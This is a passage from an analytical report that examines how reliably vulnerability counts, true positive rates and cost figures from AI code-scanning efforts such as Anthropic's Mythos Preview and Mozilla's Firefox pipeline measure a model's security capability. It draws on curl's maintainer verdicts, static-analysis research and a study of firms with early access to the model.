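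It is mild for several reasons. Many of the records were only weeks or months old, and flaws that remained secret could not be on the list. Attackers may also prefer a product that thousands of companies expose to the internet, like Ivanti's VPN appliances, to a library used inside other programs, even if the library's flaw is just as severe. An attacker who already has a working method or a stolen password doesn't need a new flaw.

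The percentage also needs a baseline, since attackers never use most vulnerabilities, whoever finds them. A fair baseline would be the exploitation rate for flaws of the same age, in the same kinds of software, that people found without AI. Two cases are also too few to give a precise estimate, and are statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. If attackers normally exploited 1% of new flaws, a random set of 442 would still contain two or fewer exploited flaws about 18% of the time.

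VulnCheck doesn't say whether the two attacks began before Claude found the flaws or after the fixes came out. That timing would be more informative than the percentage, because Claude's discovery helped to stop a real attack if attackers were already using the flaw, but publication may have helped them if they started only after the fix.

The attacks would not be much evidence of Claude's own skill at exploitation in either case. The share of flaws exploited depends on what attackers chose to do with the flaws Claude found, and it would be the same whether or not Claude could have written the exploits itself.

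## False positives and the true positive rate

A list of exploited flaws can't show whether a model's other findings are real. Anthropic's evidence that they are comes from outside firms, which reviewed 6,376 of its findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. Curl's maintainers, however, accepted only 11.1% of one batch of Anthropic's reports as vulnerabilities. There would be about 35,800 vulnerabilities among all 37,966 candidates if the first rate held, and about 4,200 if the second did.

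### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the flaws actually present that the tool finds.

- Precision = real flaws reported ÷ all reports
- Recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws in the software

Suppose that three tools examine a program with 100 vulnerabilities:

| Tool | Reports | Real | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
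|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 90% | 9% |
| Balanced | 160 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Eager | 950 | 95 | 855 | 5 | 10% | 95% |

Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities a tool misses. The cautious tool has the highest precision, yet it misses nearly all of them. If the program had 1,000 vulnerabilities and the tool still reported the same ten findings, its precision would stay at 90% but its recall would fall to 0.9%.

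Statisticians use "true positive rate" to mean recall, but Anthropic and other developers use it to mean precision. A reader with statistical training could misread 94.2% as a claim that Claude finds 94.2% of the flaws in a program.

Precision is also much easier to measure, because a reviewer only has to check the reports. Measuring recall requires knowing every flaw in the software. Researchers can estimate recall using collections of known flaws, but for ordinary software they can only wait for other people to find what the tool missed.

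### When developers stop trusting a tool

Developers had decades of experience with false alarms before language models, mostly from static analysers, which look for flaws by reading code without running it. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what the makers of Coverity, a commercial analyser, learned from selling it. When more than about 30% of the reports were false, users began to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. Users who distrusted the tool also dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

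These thresholds come from commercial experience, not an experiment. But they show that a false positive rate depends partly on the people judging the reports, who can mark a correct report as false because they don't understand it.

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) found something similar when they interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile. False positives and the way the tools presented their warnings put developers off. Nineteen said that many tools did not explain well enough what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it.

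*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning on which the developer takes no positive action. The term therefore includes correct warnings that developers ignore, but excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy up the code. Google expects the checks it shows during code review to have an effective false positive rate below 10%.

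The definition grew out of a disappointing review in 2009, when Google's engineers spent a week examining warnings from an analyser called FindBugs. Of the 3,954 warnings they looked at, they filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%) but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the warnings described real bugs that were not worth the time to fix.

### Four false positive rates for one batch

The 45 reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent to curl in November 2026 show how much the definition matters. The table uses the verdicts of curl's maintainers, who had not yet dealt with eleven of the real bugs when Stenberg wrote about them.

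| Grounds for calling a report a false positive | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong about the code | 1 | 2.2% |
| It is wrong about the code, or describes no bug | 4 | 8.9% |
| Either of these, or nobody has dealt with the bug yet | 15 | 33.3% |
| It does not describe a vulnerability under curl's policy | 40 | 88.9% |

The third row uses a definition close to Google's. Its rate will fall to 8.9% if the maintainers fix the remaining eleven bugs, which would put the scanner just within Google's 10% limit. By the definition in the last row, the scanner's false positive rate is near the maximum possible, far above Coverity's 30% threshold.

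Stenberg's reaction suggests that accuracy about the code is not enough to keep a maintainer's trust. The project joined the service willingly, but he thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings stay this trivial. He also complains that AI-written reports are too long, even for simple problems, and that people still write much better ones. Some of the scanner's proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the report and write the fix themselves. Johnson and colleagues heard much the same complaints about static analysers.

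### Missed flaws and leaked answers

Static analysers also miss many vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran six analysers on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining several analysers reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, but flagged 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions as suspicious, which would have given developers more code to check. All 192 flaws had CVE records, so somebody had already found them by other means, and nobody knows how the analysers did on flaws that remain undiscovered.

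Other researchers tried to raise precision by training a second program to discard an analyser's false alarms. Some of these filters seemed almost perfect. Kang, Aw and Lo investigated these results in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) and found that the filters had been given some of the answers. The researchers who built the filters had calculated one input, the proportion of nearby warnings that developers had acted on, from the same labels the filters were supposed to predict. Many of the warnings in the test data also appeared in the training data.

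The labels were also doubtful. The earlier studies had counted a warning as real if it disappeared from a later version of the code, but the result depended on which later version the researchers chose and often differed from human judgement. A high precision figure is therefore reliable only if the method for judging which reports are correct is reliable.

### Language models as analysers and as filters

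Language models can do either job. As analysers, the models of 2025 were imprecise. Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, tested two AI coding tools on 11 large Python web applications, and its researchers checked the results by hand. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities with a precision of 14%, and OpenAI's Codex found 21 with a precision of 18%. Semgrep competes with such tools, and both models are now old.

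Recall can be low even when a model discovers a new vulnerability. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found himself in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Given about 3,300 lines of relevant code, the model found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts and reported no bug in 66. With about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw once in 100 attempts. But while reading the results, Heelan noticed that o3 had also reported a similar flaw that nobody had known about. A single attempt would probably have missed both flaws.

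*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2025) combines a language model with a conventional analyser, CodeQL. The model identifies which functions handle untrusted data, CodeQL uses this information to search for flaws, and the model then checks CodeQL's warnings. Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, CodeQL alone found 27 (23%), while the combination with GPT-4 found 55 (46%) with slightly better precision.

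Models have been more successful at filtering out false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 433 warnings from an analyser at Tencent. The warnings included 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs, so the analyser's precision was 24%. The best methods, which combined a model with further static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. If they also kept every real bug, precision would rise to between 84% and 94%.

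Filtering saves the people who read the reports an enormous amount of work, but it can't recover a bug that the analyser never reported, so the recall of the whole system can't exceed the analyser's. In Anthropic's process, a final copy of Claude judges each report, and human reviewers then judge some of those that remain. The resulting precision describes the whole process, and even a model that guessed freely could achieve high precision if the filters were strict enough.

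### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic counts known bugs as true positives, along with bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the project doesn't try to protect against them or because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach.

By this definition, a firm could count a report as valid while agreeing that the project would not consider it a vulnerability. Most of the curl reports judged "just a bug" would probably have counted as valid. The 94.2% is therefore closer to the share of reports that are right about the code than to the share that describe vulnerabilities. The comparable figure for curl is the 91.1% of reports that described real problems, not the 11.1% that described vulnerabilities, and the 94.2% agrees with it quite well.

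Anthropic bases its definition on the firms' verdicts because they are available earlier than a maintainer's, which comes only after the finding is reported. It warns that the firms may have made mistakes in either direction, and that the number of true positives is only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to accumulate. Google similarly holds that a report should be judged by whether anyone acts on it. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or 12.4%. This percentage does not measure precision, because many reports were recent and maintainers may still intend to fix bugs they have not yet patched.

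The rate has also risen. In May it was 90.8%, on 1,900 findings. The firms have since reviewed another 4,476 and judged 4,283 of them (95.7%) valid. The increase could reflect better reports from newer models, better selection by Anthropic of what to send for review, or a change in the firms' standards, and the published totals don't show which.

### From 6,376 findings to 37,966

The firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Cornelißen points out that the rate doesn't cover the rest. Anthropic chose which findings to send and gave priority to the most severe, so the 6,376 were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error would be well under one percentage point, and 35,800 would be an excellent estimate of the number of real bugs. Help Net Security reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the May rate might describe only the best candidates.

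Reviewers seem more likely to have received the clearer cases first, but the bias could run the other way, because severe flaws are sometimes complicated and a complicated claim is easier to get wrong. Without a random sample, we can conclude only that between 6,009 and 37,599 of the candidates would pass the firms' test. The lower figure assumes that every unreviewed candidate is wrong, and the higher one that they are all right. If half of the unreviewed candidates are right, the total is about 21,800.

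These numbers are all counts of findings. Claude often reported the same bug more than once, so even a perfect estimate of the number of valid findings would overstate the number of distinct bugs.

The estimate of 4,200 has worse problems. It comes from 45 reports about one program, curl. Even if they were a random sample, the true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%, or between about 1,500 and 9,100 vulnerabilities. The sample was not random, and curl is an unusual program. Few others have been searched as thoroughly, so its remaining serious flaws are rare, and the project had recently raised its threshold for accepting reports. The reports also came from a service that skips outside review. A younger project with a looser policy might accept most of what the scanner sends.

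Curl's figures can also support the opposite conclusion, because 91.1% of its 45 reports described real problems, and applying that rate to the 37,966 candidates gives about 34,600. The same reports therefore give an estimate of either 4,200 vulnerabilities or 34,600 bugs. The firms were counting something broader than vulnerabilities, which is why their 6,009 confirmed findings can exceed the 4,200 estimate.

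Anthropic could fairly easily get a better estimate by drawing a few hundred candidates at random, removing the repeats, and asking both a firm and the maintainers to judge each one. With 400 candidates, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points.

### VulnCheck's objection

VulnCheck doubts the true positive rate because it rose while Anthropic was marking ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawing others. Garrity suspects that the people calculating the rate never learn about bad findings.

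Part of this rests on a misreading. The ledger's duplicates are repeats of Anthropic's own findings, and a repeated report of a real bug isn't a false positive. Anthropic's glossary distinguishes these duplicates from bugs that were already known. The true positive rate also covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, while the ledger contains thousands that went straight to maintainers.

The 419 withdrawn entries are a fairer target, because some were wrong. The table shows how far they and the 1,670 repeats could lower the rate, on assumptions that are as unfavourable to Anthropic as possible:

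| Assumption | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| As published | 94.2% |
| The firms had approved all 419 withdrawn findings, and all were wrong | 87.7% |
| The same, and the firms had also approved all 1,670 repeats, which are left out | 83.3% |
| The same, but with the repeats counted as false | 61.5% |

The real effect must be much smaller, since most of the repeats seem to be in reports that the firms never saw. The true positive rate falls much only if every repeat is treated as a false positive, and that changes what the rate measures.

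VulnCheck is right about the missing feedback, though. Under Anthropic's definition, the true positive rate stays the same even if a maintainer rejects a finding because it isn't a vulnerability. The published rate therefore doesn't measure how often the firms and the maintainers disagree. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a second rate based on maintainers' verdicts.

VulnCheck cites OSS Scanner's reports to curl as grounds for doubting the 94.2% figure, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the firms had not reviewed them. VulnCheck's figures were also provisional. On 9 November, it counted 34 published reports, of which curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Nine days later, curl had assessed all 45 reports, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities had fallen to five.

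### What Mythos missed in curl

Curl also provides some rare evidence about recall, because many people searched the same code just after Mythos Preview did. The scan on 6 May produced five supposed vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers accepted one. On 24 June the project released version 8.21.0, which fixed 18 vulnerabilities, more than any earlier release. According to *Release presentation*, curl's announcement of the new version, four were medium severity and 14 were low.

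Mythos Preview found one of the 18 vulnerabilities, which let curl reuse an email or file-transfer connection whose encryption settings did not match the new request. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026) reproduces curl's advisories, in which the project credits the finding to Andrew Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos". SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes all 18 to a community effort that followed the Mythos discovery, but that effort found only 17.

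Those 17 were almost certainly all in the code that the model scanned. Curl's published list of flaws shows that all 18 affected version 8.20.0, released on 29 April, a week before the 6 May scan. The newest had been there since version 8.18.0 and the oldest since version 7.7, released in March 2001. One of them could have been missing from the scanned code only if somebody had accidentally removed it during that week.

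Stenberg later published the model's notes under his user name as *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026), which shows what happened in some of the areas where other people found flaws.

| Flaw that others found | What the model had noted |
|---|---|
| A website could set cookies for unrelated sites by putting a dot at the end of a domain name | The cookie code doesn't remove the final dot, "but that only narrows matches" |
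| Curl could reuse a connection after the user had changed the private key settings | These settings are tied to the user's certificate, which curl does compare |
| Curl could free the same memory twice during login to a mail server | The login code is clean |
| Curl could use memory it had already freed when handling HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol | The HTTP/2 code is clean, apart from a minor leak |

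In the first two cases, the model looked at the right part of the code and wrongly concluded that it was safe. A researcher at the security company AISLE reported the private key flaw, the one from 2001, a week after the scan. The last two cases contradict the model's main conclusion, that curl had no memory-safety vulnerabilities. At least three of the 17 were memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The scan was set up to favour precision. Its notes include a "verification standard (no false positives)", which required the model to trace dangerous data back to an outside source, rule out earlier safety checks, and state exactly what would go wrong. Anything uncertain went on a separate list. Such a standard tends to lower recall, and here it did not achieve high precision either, at least by curl's definition. None of the checks covered whether curl had already documented the behaviour. The model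 had also demonstrated two of its five findings in running code, but the one that curl accepted was not among them. The demonstrations showed that the software behaved as described, which the maintainers did not dispute.

The scan found one of the 18 flaws, a recall of 5.6%. The true figure is probably lower, because people kept finding more flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026*, notes that the average curl vulnerability is more than eight years old when found, and that a new release looks clean only because finding problems takes time. Version 8.22.0 fixed nine more, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced another 22 for version 8.23.0. At least two of these 31 were also in the scanned code: a cookie flaw that curl (2026) dates to version 7.46.0, and a memory flaw that curl (2026) dates to version 7.86.0. Counting those two lowers recall to 5%.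 Given the usual age of curl's flaws, many of the other 29 were probably there too.

This is the recall of one scan, not of the model. The scan covered 178,000 lines, but the model read only about 64,000 of them line by line and searched the rest for particular patterns. The notes also started from the assumption that the most heavily tested parts of curl were unlikely to contain flaws. It took many researchers several weeks to find the other 17 flaws. AISLE says it found six, more than any other security organisation, and that the next AI-powered organisation found three. It also counts one flaw found by people using Anthropic's models and one by people using OpenAI's, though some of the other finders may have used those models without saying so.

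Mythos Preview looks weak in AISLE's comparison, but the other tools had also missed flaws. Stenberg wrote in May that curl had already been scanned with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, in addition to years of conventional testing. Half of the 18 flaws date from version 7 of curl, so they were present during all of those scans.

Low recall matters more to defenders than to attackers. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, but a maintainer may take an empty report as a sign that the software is safe. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl within days.

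## From a count to a capability

A developer that cites a vulnerability count as evidence of a model's ability relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The items counted are distinct, real vulnerabilities.
2. They are serious.
3. Earlier tools and people would not have found them for the same effort.
4. The model found them, rather than its harness or the people who helped it.
5. The result carries over to other software, and from finding flaws to attacking with them.

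Most of the Anthropic findings that outsiders have checked are real bugs, but some are duplicates, and a project such as curl may not accept a real bug as a vulnerability. Their severity is less certain, because maintainers gave high or critical ratings far less often than Claude did, and attackers exploit few flaws of any rating.

Even an accurate count of serious flaws would be weak evidence of a model's ability if another model could have found them for the same money, if people did most of the work, or if the method worked on only one kind of software.

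### What the search cost

Anthropic gives fairly complete figures for its search of OpenBSD. The main discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which data has arrived over a network connection. An attacker can send a number so far out of range that a subtraction overflows. The number then passes two checks, one for being below one limit and one for being above another, which the programmers had assumed was impossible. OpenBSD then tries to write to an invalid address and crashes.

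The search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, or about $20 per run. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody can know in advance which run will succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw has to include the other runs.

The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so it isn't quite the price of the flaw either. Nor does it predict what the next serious flaw would cost, because one success doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. Another $20,000 search might find nothing as serious. A search of FFmpeg found several important vulnerabilities in several hundred runs, for about $10,000. Help Net Security puts the usual cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be of high severity.

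These costs would support a claim about capability only if they were compared with the cost of finding the same flaws another way. The age of the OpenBSD flaw helps a little, because it shows that reviewers and testing tools missed it for 27 years. But nobody knows how many hours they spent on that part of the code, and old flaws are common.

Mozilla said top researchers could have found any of the 271 Firefox bugs, but finding them all might have taken years, so AI may still have saved a lot of time. According to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*, Mozilla also doesn't expect AI to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability.

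### Cheaper models on the same flaws

Within two days of Glasswing's launch, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheaper models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and some background about the surrounding code. The models had no tools, and each gave a single answer.

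All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. It is a fairly simple overflow, in which the function accepts up to 400 bytes of data but has only 96 bytes of space left for it. One of the models costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it completely, another explained most of it, and a third, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code robust.

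Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He uses "the system" to mean everything that decides where to look, checks the results and gets the vulnerabilities fixed.

The obvious objection is that Fort had shown the models where to look. For OpenBSD, the prompt even included a hint to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the key to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a full search, but argues that a good harness narrows the search in much the same way. This is partly right, but a harness that runs a model on every function in an operating system also produces a false alarm each time the model wrongly flags a function.

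A reader raised this problem by giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, which the model still called vulnerable. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired function. Only one answered correctly every time, and three reported a vulnerability every time. For those three, spotting the original flaw is almost no evidence of skill, because they gave the same answer whether or not the flaw was there.

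Two other security companies repeated the test with less help for the models. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the whole file that contained each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None found either flaw reliably, though they did better when given only the faulty function. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided the file into sections. Separate copies of the model then examined one section each and could also read the rest of the project.

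The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the set-up matters:

| What Opus 4.6 received | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file (Semgrep) | Missed in 8 of 8 runs | Right function in 7 of 8, but never as the main finding |
| Only the faulty function (Semgrep) | Complete in 1 of 8, mostly right in the other 7 | Right function and type of flaw in 8 of 8 |
| The file, which the model divided into sections (Vidoc) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |

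A public model could therefore find the harder flaw reliably once someone had chosen the right file and a suitable way of reading it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed that flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, so the choice of model mattered too. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's findings in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, an encryption library.

None of these tests included Mythos Preview, so they can't measure its lead. They also used fewer runs than Anthropic did. Opus 4.6 failed in all eight attempts on that OpenBSD file, but its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 30%, and Anthropic needed only one success in a thousand runs. However, Anthropic's runs covered a whole operating system, while Semgrep and Vidoc knew which file to use.

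Fort tried to answer the objection with a simple scanner that examines every file in a project. It asks a cheap model for a briefing on the file, makes another request to find flaws, and then runs several rounds of review to try to reject false alarms. Fort's *System Over Model* reports that six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file that contained it, and correctly raised no alarm about it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired version. One small model that had previously called the repaired function vulnerable every time got it right every time with the scanner. Fort reports no such test for the OpenBSD flaw.

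He also ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel. It produced hundreds of findings, and AISLE used stronger coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, and a maintainer had confirmed at least one. Another was a memory flaw about 26 years old, and FreeBSD had not yet decided how severe it was. All of this, plus a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees, which excludes the time people spent on review.

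This is good evidence that cheap models can find real flaws without anyone pointing them to the right function. It doesn't show that they would have found what Mythos Preview found. The FreeBSD flaw might have been among the hundreds of findings from a full scan but ranked too low for anyone to read.

### What Mozilla's pipeline contributed

Mozilla is unusually open about the work its staff put into the Firefox results. It attributes the improvement to more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

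Mozilla's early experiments used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. The main change was a harness that let a model write and run a test case to check whether a suspected flaw was real. Mozilla built the harness on its existing fuzzing system after Anthropic sent it a first batch of bugs in February 2026.

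Engineers first had Opus 4.6 run small searches for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, and watched it work so they could improve the prompts. They then ran many searches at once, each aimed at a particular file. Human judgement and automated signals determined which parts of the code to search. Mozilla built a larger pipeline around the harness to remove known issues, track bugs and get fixes released. It revised the pipeline many times with the engineers who received the reports, and says that such a pipeline has to be specific to each project.

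The model therefore had a lot of help deciding where to look and proving what it found. Over 100 people also wrote code, but much of their work went into fixing bugs, which doesn't reduce the model's share of the credit for finding them.

Anthropic's own harness is simpler, and Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities without human help after the first prompt. Anthropic takes this as evidence of the model's ability. Fort points out that the same set-up is a system that includes file ranking, automatic crash detection and a second review. Both descriptions are accurate. But these parts are easy to build, so a capable outsider with access to the model could probably reproduce most of its performance.

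Other research confirms that a harness can matter as much as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a bug-fixing test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Finding vulnerabilities is a different task, but a change of harness could easily double a vulnerability count too.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) studied vulnerabilities directly. They ran 24 combinations of model and software on one real program whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised descriptions of them. For four of the models, they also compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that came with a map of how the program's functions call each other. They gave more weight to severe flaws and averaged the results of two runs.

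| Model | Gain from the better prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small) | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range) | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 (strong but cheap) | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (among the most capable then available) | 2% |

Stronger models gained less from the extra help, which supports Anthropic's view that a top model needs little guidance. However, even the minimal prompt ran inside a scanner that had already picked out suspicious files, so the 2% measures the value of the additional help, not of the whole harness.

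The study also found that the most expensive models had little advantage in the number of flaws they found. Some cheaper models did about as well for roughly a tenth of the cost, though the top models had low rates of false reports. The best combination found only 60.4% of the 265 confirmed flaws over two runs, and 14.3% of the flaws turned up in only one model's results. A company that adds a second model may therefore find more flaws even if that model is no better than its first.

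### Changing only the model

Counts are strongest as evidence of capability when they compare two models under the same procedure. If the target, harness, budget and counting rules stay the same, a difference in the count is probably due to the model. The absolute counts may still be inflated, but the inflation affects both models. Anthropic used this design in its crash test on the OSS-Fuzz projects, where Mythos Preview took control of some targets and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

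Mozilla makes a similar argument from experience. Once it had built its pipeline, it could easily swap models, and it found that a better model improved every stage, from spotting a bug to demonstrating and explaining it. About 308 of the security fixes released in April were for bugs the pipeline found with Mythos Preview, and about 37 were for bugs it found with other models. Opus 4.6 had already searched some of the code, so the easier bugs there were gone before Mythos Preview searched it.

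Mozilla doesn't say how many searches each model ran to produce that ratio of about eight to one. If Mythos Preview ran eight times as many, the two models found vulnerabilities at the same rate per search. The jump in Firefox's monthly totals is also weak evidence of the model's capability, because Mozilla was changing the model, expanding the pipeline and assigning more people to the work at the same time.

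Schneier quotes a Mozilla statement that contains the more familiar comparison, 22 bugs from Opus 4.6 and then 271 from Mythos Preview. This comparison is even weaker evidence of capability, because the model, the team, the harness and the amount of searching all changed between the two figures. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* explains that Anthropic's own researchers found the 22 over two weeks in February. The counts therefore don't show that the newer model is twelve times better, as readers might conclude.

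Even a fair comparison applies only to the procedure used. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, better prompts and a map of the code helped the small model far more than they helped GPT-5.5, so the gap between the two models was larger without this help. A developer who tests both models in a bare harness will report a bigger lead than one who gives both of them plenty of help, and both reports would be correct.

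### Other software, other flaws and attacks

In their Schneier on Security essay, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They expect Mythos Preview to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and the specialised software of regional banks, but they cite no test of this prediction. An attacker who knew one of those fields well might supply the knowledge the model lacked.

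One reader of the essay replied that such software is usually so insecure that nobody needs a model like Mythos to find flaws in it. Both claims can be true, because a model could be less skilled at reading unfamiliar code and still find more flaws there, since there are more to find. The reverse happened with curl, which yielded one accepted vulnerability in May because many people had already searched it. A model's count for one program therefore doesn't predict its count for another, even if it is equally skilled at searching both.

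Skill may also vary between types of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic checker can confirm them. Reports are harder to verify when the flaw depends on what a program is supposed to allow, as when a website lets a customer see someone else's order by changing a number in the address. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on flaws of this kind, and Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An earlier Claude model was just as precise and found 69% more of the known flaws.

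Semgrep, which sells its own scanner, admits that the comparison was uneven. A language model graded Mythos's answers, while the others were graded by a fixed matching rule, and Mythos ran in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once. Mythos's low rank is still a reason not to assume that a model with a record of finding memory errors will lead on everything.

Inferring offensive ability from a count is harder still. Mozilla rates a memory flaw "high" based on the kind of error it causes, without building an exploit, and says that one such flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox. Models that were almost equal at causing crashes have also differed clearly in tests of exploitation. Some evidence of offensive ability doesn't depend on a count. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely, and had a complete working exploit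 the next morning. That is only an anecdote, but it is closer to what an attacker would do than finding thousands of flaws without exploiting them.

### Firms with early access

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, has studied what happened at the companies that received Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The 13 are IBM, which joined in May, and the launch partners, including Anthropic. The main data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

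Mosk uses difference-in-differences, measuring how much each group's monthly disclosures changed after the launch and attributing the gap between the two changes to access. This works only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. Mosk found no clear sign that the groups diverged in the months before access, and found no effect when testing an imaginary launch date a year earlier.

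The results were:

- **Disclosures** at Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm per month. Adding nine Russian firms to the comparison changed almost nothing, because they had published only ten vulnerabilities.
- **High-impact disclosures** rose by about 150%. "High-impact" here means that the CVSS rating of potential damage was above the median.
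- **Fixes** were no slower. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.
- **The share exploited within a month** fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of its earlier rate of 1.4%.

This is better evidence than a headline count. It has a comparison group and covers many kinds of software, and most of the large vendors in it issue CVE records for their own products, so they accept that the flaws are real. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a test can confirm. That is some evidence against the worry that AI helps only with memory errors.

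### How much of the rise was due to Mythos?

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The percentages below are converted from Mosk's estimates, which are in logarithms. For example, a coefficient of 0.784 means a rise of e^0.784 − 1, or 119%.

| Comparison | Rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 119% |
| 27 larger Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
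| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Opus 4.6 from February | 63% |
| 26 large firms from other countries, to the end of May | 40% |

Chinese firms are an imperfect match for Glasswing firms. Even the 27 larger ones each published only about five vulnerabilities a month before the launch, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules around the launch, but public data could not reveal flaws that the authorities had kept entirely secret.

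The large firms in the last row, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, are more similar to the Glasswing firms. The smaller effect may partly reflect the shorter period, since the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. Some of the 26 firms may also have had Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from about 28 disclosures a month to 67 in April and May, and then to more than 700 after Anthropic expanded the programme in June. This surge supports Mosk's conclusion if Oracle had access to Mythos, but otherwise it shows that a firm can increase its disclosures this much without it.

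The two main groups differed in their access to several AI models, not only Mythos Preview. Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May. The estimate with a separate effect for Opus 4.6 doesn't remove the influence of these later models. It may also understate the effect of Mythos Preview, since some partners were using the model in March, before its official launch. Glasswing members also shared up to $100 million in usage credits, so they differed from other firms in budget as well as model access.

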